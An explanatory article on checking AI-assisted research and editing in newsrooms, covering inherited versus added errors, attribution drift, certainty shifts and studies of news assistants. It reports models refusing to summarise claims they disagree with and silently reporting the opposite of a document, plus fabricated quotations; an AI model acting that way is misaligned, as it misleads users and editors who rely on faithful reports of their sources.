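# Human review of AI-assisted research and editing: how source quality and editor judgement affect the result

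## What does a reviewer of AI-assisted text check, and against what?

Human review of AI-assisted text means checking what a language model has helped to find, summarise, draft or edit before anyone publishes it or relies on it. The reviewer may be an editor, a reporter, a researcher checking a literature summary, or a rater paid by the hour. News organisations rely heavily on this review, and some require a person's approval before publication. How well it works depends on the quality of the material that went into the model and the quality of the checking afterwards, two things that people tend to conflate. A careful editor can still approve a false story if the sources are bad, and good sources do little for a draft if nobody checks it against them.

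For *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch news organisations in mid-2023. One journalist described pasting links into a model to get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine. Another objected to asking a model to summarise a thirty-page report, because reading and doubting the report is the reporter's job. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the objection doesn't depend on how good they are, because someone who hasn't read the report has less to check the summary against.

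### One story, five stages

In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site called Cwmbran Life, published an April Fools' story claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the figure and a quotation from a resident. He marked the piece as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger national news site had copied it without his permission, and he never managed to get the copy taken down. In April 2025, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, Black searched for his old pranks and found Google's AI tool presenting the record as real. A learner-driver website was repeating it too.

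No one reviewed the output of Google's tool before the person searching saw it. In an imaginary newsroom, a reporter writing a light feature on Welsh roads gives a model three sources: Black's original, the national site's copy and the driving site's page. The model's draft contains the world record and a sentence about a plaque that the town council put up to celebrate. None of the three sources mentions a plaque. An editor has twenty minutes to review the draft, and the newspaper publishes whatever she leaves in. The item passes through sources, model, draft, reviewer and publication, and it can pick up a falsehood at more than one of these stages.

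### What the model does with the sources

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. It bases each prediction on its context and on patterns it learned in training from a very large body of text. The context is everything that comes with the request, including the instruction, any documents and the conversation so far.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, includes a search test in which the model calls a search tool, the tool runs the query, and the results go into the model's context. The model then writes from those results, so if the search engine ranks a copied prank highly, the model works from the prank. When summarising, the model writes in the same way from a document already in its context, with an instruction to be brief. When drafting, it writes something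 new around the notes or source pages in its context. When editing, it works from the reporter's own copy, but it still generates a new version rather than only striking out words. A request to tighten a paragraph can therefore produce one that omits "police believe".

Grounding means making a model answer from supplied or retrieved documents instead of from what it learned in training. It is the standard remedy for invented claims, and it gives the reviewer documents to check the answer against. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested AI tools on the kind of document search reporters do, and note in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* that grounding works well when the sources are reliable and complete. Missing information, outdated pages or poor material can still lead to errors, and a model may also confidently claim more than its documents support.

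### Inherited and added errors

The world record in the imaginary draft is an inherited error, a false statement that the model repeated from the source. The plaque is an added error, a false or unsupported statement that the model introduced.

"Hallucination" is the usual name for an added error that reads as plausible, such as an invented reference or one of the fabricated quotations that have appeared in print. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, notes that researchers use the word in two senses: text that is false about the world, and text that is unfaithful, meaning that it departs from the input. A summary that says water is odourless is true but unfaithful if the source passage says water has a smell. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) further divides unfaithful text into distortions of what the source contains and additions that a reader could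 not infer from it. Some additions in that study were true background knowledge, but more than 90% were erroneous. The summarisers of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so that figure is out of date. True additions still occur, however, and an editor has to find out where they came from.

Whether an error is inherited or added depends on the documents the model was given, so a reviewer can't tell from the error alone. For example, a person made up the quotation from Black's resident in 2020, and a model that repeats it in a draft has copied its source correctly. A reader would still take the quotation for a hallucination, because the resident doesn't exist and nobody said those words. An editor who blames the model will look for a better one, but a better model would have copied the quotation too.

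One model can also be better than another at staying close to a document but worse at being right about the world. Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 that, on the FACTS tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document (74.2% against 69.0%), but much lower on factual questions that called for a web search (63.9% against 83.8%). The exact gaps deserve little weight, because the two tests differ in other ways and answers too vague to be useful also count as failures on the document test. Still, a newspaper that chose its model by only one of these scores could easily choose the wrong one for the job.

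This problem predates AI. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, traced claims from scientific papers through 462 university press releases to 668 news stories. When the press release stated a causal link more strongly than the paper did, 81% of the stories also overstated it. When the release kept to the paper, 18% of the stories overstated the link, and the journalists had added the exaggeration themselves. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study on releases from 2014 and 2015 and found 82% and 16%. Both studies found a similar contrast for stories that presented animal research as if it were about people. The contrast for health advice did not reappear in the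 second study. Bratton and colleagues suspect their measure, which would have counted a reporter as exaggerating for adding a line about not eating too much chocolate. Both studies are observational, and press officers and reporters may sometimes have chosen the same strong wording independently. Even so, most of the exaggeration was in the press releases before journalists wrote their stories.

### Three ways to check a draft

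The editor can read the draft without consulting any other documents, checking whether it is consistent, whether the dates and sums are possible, and whether anything contradicts what she knows. This is quick, but it catches neither error in the roundabout story unless she happens to know Cwmbran well. Black chose the record because it could plausibly be true of a new town, since linking houses by roundabouts is often the easiest way to build one. The plaque is plausible too, because councils do put them up.

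A reviewer can compare the draft with its sources, claim by claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this check exactly. A sentence *s* from the draft passes if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the passage that is supposed to support it. The listener may do a little reasoning. In the paper's example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the sentence that he was 25 when the album came out, although the passage doesn't give his age. If a sentence depends on context, the reviewer has to spell that context out before applying the test, because "he was 25" can't be checked until it's clear who "he" is and what time is meant.

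The plaque fails this test because Cwmbran Life did not report that the council put one up, but the claim that Guinness World Records had recognised the town passes, since it appeared in the version Black first published. Spending longer on the comparison would not expose this inherited error, because the draft and the source agree. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly leave the quality of the source outside their test and avoid judging whether a sentence is true. A correct sentence can therefore fail too, as it would have if the model had written that Cwmbran holds no such record.

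The press-release research has the same limitation. Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the peer-reviewed paper, so their method could not detect anything the scientists had overstated in the paper itself. They warn that many papers already contain exaggeration, so the study's counts are probably too low.

An editor who opens the sources to compare them may still notice a problem with one of them. Black's own page carried a label from the first afternoon, and anyone who read it there would have stopped. But this requires the editor to judge the source as well as check for a match. If the national site's copy never carried the label, an editor who opened only that copy would not have seen it.

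The last check is to test the claim against independent evidence, which for the roundabouts means asking Guinness World Records or counting on a map. It is the slowest of the three checks and the only one designed to expose an inherited error. It can be hard to tell whether evidence is independent. The imaginary reporter's three pages all went back to one man's joke, so their agreement looked like corroboration but wasn't. Evidence is independent only if it could have come out differently when the original was false, which rules out copies.

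False claims repeated across the web make a reviewer's check harder. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes posting an article on his own site in 2026 that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim. A rival reporter then tried to claim first place with her own article, but failed. Germain's best guess is that more pages contained his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false.

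### Counting what gets through

A small model shows how sources and checking combine. It is an illustration and not a finding, and nobody measured the numbers in it. Let *S* be the number of inherited errors in a draft and *M* the number of added errors. Let $c_s$ and $c_m$ be the catch rates for each, a catch rate being the share of errors that the reviewer finds. Then

$$\text{errors published} = S(1 - c_s) + M(1 - c_m).$$

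Suppose a draft contains two inherited errors and two added ones, and an editor only compares it with its sources. She finds three quarters of added errors, so $c_m = 0.75$. By the argument above, she finds no inherited errors, however skilled she is, so $c_s = 0$.

| Change to the process | Inherited errors left | Added errors left | Total published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A better model halves the added errors | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
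| Better sources halve the inherited errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Independent checks catch half the inherited errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Even a perfect comparison, with $c_m = 1$, would leave two errors in print. Better sources and independent checks are equally effective here, so a newsroom might choose between them on cost.

The ranking depends on which class of error the reviewer misses more of, because halving a class also halves the number of those errors that get past the reviewer. With these catch rates and two inherited errors, a better model helps more than better sources once the draft has more than eight added errors. This is the case when a careless model works from excellent documents, but probably not when a good model searches the open web. The formula also counts a misspelt street name and an invented quotation as one error each, and it assumes that the editor introduces no mistakes.

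Its worst simplification is to treat the catch rates as constants, when real ones vary with the task, the time available and what the reviewer expects of the machine. Overreliance means accepting a model's output or advice when it is wrong. It is a behaviour, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and so differs from trust, which is a state of mind. An editor who distrusts the tool can still overrely on it by approving a wrong paragraph because the page closes in ten minutes. Automation bias, one of the usual explanations, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

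People affected by automation bias may follow a system's bad advice or miss errors because the system failed to flag them. Mosier and colleagues include these missed errors in a definition of the bias reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when a decision aid gave no alert than when they had no aid.

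That matters for the arithmetic because *M* and $c_m$ may not change independently. Suppose a better model reduces the added errors from two to one, but the editor, finding fewer faults, reads less closely and her catch rate falls from 0.75 to 0.5. On average, half an added error still gets through, as do both inherited errors.

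## What errors does AI add when its sources are sound?

If every source is sound, *S* in the formula above is zero, and the reviewer has to catch only the errors the model adds. Models still invent material in recent experiments. Many of their errors are subtler, though. The model keeps the facts but changes who they are attributed to or how certain they seem.

### Answering questions from a file of documents

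To test document search, Hagar and colleagues assembled 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, much like the file a reporter might build up over a long story: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked three AI tools five questions, ranging from the dominant arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. They repeated each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded.

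ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for passages that matched the question and answered from those. NotebookLM also attached citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro took in the whole file at once, about 923,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses, while the other two gave 15 each. One of the three researchers then read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked whatever the documents didn't support.

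Twelve of the 40 responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Half of the hallucinations were false but plausible, and another 14% were what the researchers call alarming, meaning fundamentally distorted or made up. In one of these, ChatGPT described the ban as American lawmakers' reciprocal response to Chinese policy, an idea that does not appear in the document it cited. Several hallucinations involved fabricated quotations.

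Most of the errors were of two subtler types. One is unsupported characterisation, in which the model describes a document in terms that nothing in it supports. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners". Such descriptions may well be true and look harmless, but the tools made the same kind of guess about what speakers intended, which can get a newspaper into serious trouble.

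The other error is attribution drift, in which a named person's claim becomes a plain statement of fact. The model turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes it softened the claim with a phrase such as "is seen as" but still didn't say who saw it that way. Readers then can't judge the claim by who made it. Drift is also easy to miss when comparing a draft with its sources, because the words are in the transcript. An editor who checks only whether the claim appears there may well approve it. She also has to check who said it and whether anyone at the hearing disagreed.

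The percentages are much less certain than the two patterns. NotebookLM's 13% is 2 responses out of 15, and if all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least this wide between it and the other two would still appear about 15% of the time. The paper's results section gives 15 responses for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini, but its methods section gives the reverse. The mistake looks to be in the results, since ChatGPT couldn't take the largest set of documents and the reported share of alarming errors matches only the counts in the methods. ChatGPT's and Gemini's rates are both 40% with either set of counts. The study covers one topic with one annotator, and it tested versions from July and August 2025, so its percentages don't measure the tools reporters use now.

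Newer tests are much larger, but they cover a different set of models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports more than 4,000 runs in which 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and use, answered questions about documents. The most reliable model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers 1.19% of the time, while some models with far more parameters exceeded 25%. Fabrication rose steeply as the documents grew from 32,000 tokens to 200,000.

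Models often make mistakes when asked about things the documents don't contain. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) measured separately how well models read documents and how often they fabricated answers to questions about people or things that didn't exist. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on reading but fabricated answers to 30.4% of the questions about nonexistent people or things. So a model that correctly summarises a minister's speech may still invent an answer when a reporter asks what she said about housing, if she never mentioned it. Fabrication mostly increased with longer files. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, although Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated less with long files than with short ones.

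These open-weight models were available around Christmas 2025. Neither test covers the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that most newsrooms would try first. The nearest figure for those is Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0% on the FACTS document test. None of these numbers is comparable with the 30% from the TikTok study, which counted every long response with at least one fault.

### Summaries that claim too much

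A summary has to leave things out, and qualifications are often what it omits first. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by turning a finding about a counted group into a statement about a whole class (which linguists call a generic), changing a past-tense result to the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

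One of their examples is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The abstract concluded that a weekly dose at either of two strengths was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe", although the conclusion doesn't mention safety.

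Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Between 65 and 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one, depending on how the researchers worded the request. The number was up to 93 for LLaMA 3.3 and between 24 and 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the abstracts. For the full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those medical experts had written for the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*.

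The measure behind these figures is strict. It counts even a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which newspaper editors make routinely, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of misleading summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee say a generic claim is fine when the evidence supports it, and they didn't assess whether it did. Their result is still worrying because the most common change was from a claim about a counted group to one about a whole class, which can make a result in a few hundred patients sound true of patients in general.

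The ten models were also already in use by March 2025. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), asked scientists, lay people and newer chatbots to rate scientific conclusions. The chatbots rated generic conclusions more highly than either group of people did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, which the people clearly did not. This suggests the tendency persists in newer models, but the study collected ratings rather than summaries, so it doesn't show how often the tendency appears in their summaries.

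A more recent study measured a related error, a change in how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models summarise, paraphrase or simplify 500 academic abstracts, then matched each finding in the output with the original. Depending on the model, 15% to 25% of the findings changed in certainty, and they became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain. For 800 full radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they hadn't validated the matching step against human judgement. The models were small or open, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

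Models can also misreport a document when they disagree with its central claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Each pair was identical except for the central claim, which the model would accept in one document and reject in the other. Both documents presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully about 99% of the time when it agreed with the document and 66.7% of the time when it didn't. Every model in the study had such a gap, ranging from 4 percentage points to Claude's 32.

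This problem also affects sound sources. Most of the rejected claims were false, but a sound source can contain a false statement. For example, an accurate transcript of a politician getting the unemployment figures wrong is a sound source, and a reporter who asks for a summary needs the figures the politician gave. Sound sources can also contain surprising claims, as news often does. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the claims it agreed with. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment, and it also treated correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect.

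A reviewer will notice when a model refuses to report a claim, but may miss it when the model silently reports the opposite. On documents about health, science and social bias that it disagreed with, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases, its main failure, and silently reported the opposite in 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open research model, silently reported the opposite in 46.9% of cases at one stage of its training. A separate model judged all the responses. The 99% figure for documents the model agreed with also probably overstates how faithfully models report sources, because those documents were short and stated one claim with full confidence, which left few hedges to drop.

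### Editing the author's own copy

When a reporter asks a model to tighten her own paragraph, she is the source, so nobody is better able to notice a change of meaning. But she may not look for one, because she asked only for an edit.

Belem and colleagues also tested single sentences, which don't need to be shortened, using 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each scientific finding and, separately, rewrote it as if for *The New York Times*. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings, depending on the model, and news rewriting changed 44% to 75%. For the radiology sentences, the range was 13% to 38%. One radiology report listed lung disease among several possible explanations for a space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to lung disease.

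The researchers reran the news task on larger models, including some from spring 2026. The last column below shows the total minus the increases.

| Model | Findings whose certainty changed | Became more certain | Became less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Most of the models in the study tended to make claims more certain, but GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. A reviewer who has learned to look for missing hedges would therefore miss most of GPT-5.4's changes in certainty.

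Journalists change certainty too, as the press-release studies found. When the researchers applied the same measure to news stories that people had written about these findings, it flagged 23.9% of them. The comparison is rough, because a reporter may have interviewed the scientist and had good reason to use a stronger verb. The measure also relies on GPT-5.4 mini's judgement. The 129 people who rated a sample of the same pairs agreed with one another only weakly, although the model matched their average better than a typical rater did. Reasonable editors would therefore disagree about some of the changes it counts.

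Telling the model what to preserve helps somewhat. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. The instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to make claims more certain, but around 40% of sentences still became either more or less certain. Vaguer instructions may do harm. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled.

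The two studies also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero and recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that temperature zero made changes of certainty more common in every model they tried. The studies used different tasks, models and measures, so both results may be right, but a newsroom can't take either as general advice.

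There are signs of the same loss outside experiments. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words of abstract. Researchers letting models polish their prose could explain the drop, but so could the field growing more boastful for other reasons.

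Asking only for grammar corrections doesn't reliably preserve a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Three models revised the same first drafts using the same comments, with instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar corrections alone. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. It dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which no longer supports the conclusion.

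The study measured how far each essay moved on a numerical map that places texts with similar meanings close together. It doesn't report how often a grammar edit altered a conclusion. The models' revisions moved further than the students' own and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Position on such a map also depends on style, which the models changed a great deal, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56% in supposedly minimal edits. Some of the expert's comments asked for changes to the argument, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that including the comments helped to limit the shift. These were fairly small models working on student essays, so the finding is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in a newsroom.

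The same researchers also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who let the model write much of the text than among people who had no model. Those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, and people without strong views may have relied on it more.

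### When one edit follows another

Copy often goes through a model more than once. A reporter shortens it, an editor asks for a new opening, and somebody later wants a version for the website. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes add up when a model's output becomes its next input. Whether changes in certainty add up depends on the material. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, the certainty of scientific findings changed mostly on the first pass, while that of radiology sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five.

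The largest test of repeated editing is by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and computer code. Thousands of free-form edits would be hard to mark by hand, so they used edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each kind of expense and then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into date order. Perfect editing would restore the original ledger. A program for each field scores how much of the original has been recovered. The recipe program penalises a change from 200 grams of butter to 800, but ignores a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

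Each document went through ten of these round trips, or twenty edits. The three best models scored as follows, where 100 means the final document matched the original perfectly.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The averages declined steadily, but individual documents could go through many round trips with almost no damage and then lose ten points or more in one. These rare failures account for about 80% of all the damage. By the twentieth edit, 38% of Gemini's documents and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one. An editor who spot-checks a few edits and finds them clean therefore learns little about the next one. The weaker models mostly lost material, which an editor might notice from the length alone, while the stronger models tended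 to keep the material but introduce errors into it.

An ordinary newsroom edit is less demanding than this test, in which the instructions restructure a whole document and nobody corrects anything between edits. Few stories go through a model twenty times. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a news story, and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Models did better on code than on ordinary prose. Leaving out unrelated background files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, so people who usually upload a whole folder could easily improve their results by uploading only the relevant files.

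Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading and writing files and running code, even though such tools let a model change one line without writing out the whole text again. GPT-5.4 did worse by about three points. They say their set-up was basic, and a better one might reverse the result. However, performance on *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 editing tasks built for AI agents, also fell substantially as tasks grew longer and required the model to preserve more of the document's structure.

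### One sentence, condensed

Suppose a reporter on the imaginary newspaper asks a model to shorten a 39-word sentence she has written: "Dr Elin Rees, who led the council's road survey, said the new markings may have contributed to a fall in minor collisions at three of the town's roundabouts, although traffic also fell over the two years of the study." The model returns ten words: "New road markings have cut collisions at the town's roundabouts."

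| What to compare | Original | Condensed version |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | Dr Rees, who led the council's survey | Nobody |
| How sure she is | "may have contributed" | "have cut" |
| What fell | Minor collisions | Collisions |
| Where | Three roundabouts | The town's roundabouts |
| Over what period | Two years | Not stated |
| Another possible cause | Less traffic | None |

An editor who checks names, dates and numbers will find nothing wrong with the short version, because it doesn't contain any. It also reads better than the original. Searching the source for the main words won't help either, because it mentions markings, collisions and roundabouts too. The editor has to compare each claim in the short version with the original sentence, checking who said it, how strongly and about what.

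Leaving out Dr Rees is attribution drift, and it hides that the praise for the council's markings comes from the council's own survey. Belem and colleagues counted changes like the one from "may have contributed" to "have cut". Extending the claim from three roundabouts to the whole town is close to the overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), a framework for revising academic papers, notes that words such as "may" and "suggests" can be part of the claim itself. An editor can check whether a wording change affects the claim by imagining Dr Rees reading the paper the next morning. She wouldn't mind losing her title, but she would object to "have cut".

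A shorter version can still be faithful: "New road markings may have helped cut minor crashes at three roundabouts, the head of a council survey said." This is 19 words, about half the length of the original. It leaves out the fall in traffic, which four more words, "though traffic fell too", would restore. The editor has to judge whether the omission is acceptable.

To check the model's edits, the editor needs the reporter's original, because an intermediate version may already contain errors. If an earlier pass through the model had changed "may have contributed to" to "contributed to", the latest edit would look like a fair shortening of that version.

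## What happens when the sources are wrong, missing or out of date?

A reporter who asks a model to shorten her own sentence knows where its facts came from, but when she uses an assistant that searches the web, she hasn't chosen the sources and may never open them. Any falsehood in those pages counts towards *S* in the formula, the inherited errors that an editor can't find by comparing a draft with its sources.

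### How a page gets into an answer

Companies publish little about how their assistants search, but the general process is well known. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, opens some of the pages a search engine returns, and often cuts them into passages. It keeps the passages that best match the question, commonly by placing both on a numerical map of meaning like the one in the study of student essays. The model then writes one answer from those passages, usually with links.

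How well a passage matches a question doesn't measure whether the passage is true. A prank about roundabouts matches a question about roundabouts very well. Search engines also use a site's reputation to rank pages, which keeps out some unreliable material, but on an obscure subject there may be no reputable page to rank above the prank.

Splitting pages into passages can make outdated or unreliable sources harder to spot. A page usually carries its date and any "satire" label at the top, so a passage from the middle may reach the model without either. Retractions can also be missed, because a journal can mark its own copy of a paper as retracted while a copy on the author's website stays unchanged.

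Pages can also disagree without any of them being wrong. A report from the evening of an earthquake and one from a month later will give different death tolls, each correct when published. The model can choose one, give both with their dates, or combine them into an account that was never true. If the search finds nothing useful, the model can report that or use its training data, which stops at some past date.

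### Four assistants and 22 broadcasters

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to each assistant in May and June 2025. Audiences really search for these questions, such as who the Pope is or how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. Each request began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions.

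Then 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without being told which assistant wrote each one. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the common questions. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. For accuracy, a significant issue meant one that could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

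The 31% mostly measures bad attribution rather than bad sources. The journalists judged whether the pages an assistant cited supported its claims, and an answer with no direct links also counted as a significant issue. An answer that faithfully repeated a false page could therefore pass. The journalists described unsuitable pages in their comments, some of which appear below, but the study doesn't count those pages separately.

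One product also accounts for much of the overall figure. The last column of this table excludes misquotations and is based on the study's raw counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a serious sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any serious problem falls from 45% to 34%. Gemini credited a broadcaster with information but gave no link, or linked to a different source, in more than half of its answers, while no other assistant did this in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini did this because it was asked to use the broadcaster's sources. If so, the test itself caused some of the sourcing problems.

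Gemini was still no worse than the others on the facts. It misquoted people more often, but even when misquotations count as inaccuracies, all four assistants have inaccuracy rates between 18% and 22%. An editor therefore can't judge an answer's accuracy by how well it cites its sources, although bad citations will slow her down. The journalists' feedback suggested that checking one answer could take several hours.

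The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. But their project teams did check whether the evidence supported each significant issue. That check could remove false alarms, but it wasn't designed to find errors in answers that a journalist had passed. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, but these figures are based on only about 120 answers per broadcaster, so comparisons between countries are not very reliable.

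### Bad pages and bad citations

When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The publisher is reputable and the article may well have been correct when it came out, so an editor who checked only the site's name and the wording would have found nothing wrong. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot answered with a 2022 video about NATO's first meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

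Perplexity drew on a satirical column to explain to Radio France why people hate Tesla. It reported that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could bring shame on the driver, and nothing in the answer marked this as a joke. Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin has been president. The Belgian journalist who rated the answer didn't dispute the dates, but noted that these pages leave out the two constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office.

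Besides these faults in the sources, assistants make errors of attribution, in which the cited page may be sound but doesn't contain what the assistant credits to it. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT attributed a quotation from Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker. Several assistants also invented links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted articles on controversial subjects.

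The two groups need different checks.

| What went wrong | Example | Does comparing the answer with the cited page expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The page is out of date | Vaccine trial from 2006 | Only if the editor looks at the date |
| The page is a joke | Shame at the family dinner | Only if she recognises the joke |
| The page leaves something out | Kremlin account of Putin's terms | No |
| The page names another speaker | Svyrydenko's words given to Zelensky | Yes |
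| The page doesn't exist | Invented link | Yes, at once |

Some errors don't fit into either group. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau had called Trump's measures a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. The Radio-Canada journalist thought the misquotation probably came from those reports. If so, the error is partly inherited from the reporters' wording and partly added by the model, which put the whole phrase in quotation marks.

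Out-of-date answers can also come from the model's training. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope in at least one answer. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini cited no page, so this report counts its error as added, though the statement had been true a few weeks earlier. Fresher sources won't help if the model doesn't use them. Gemini described Trump's re-election as something that might still happen while citing a White House page with the correct information.

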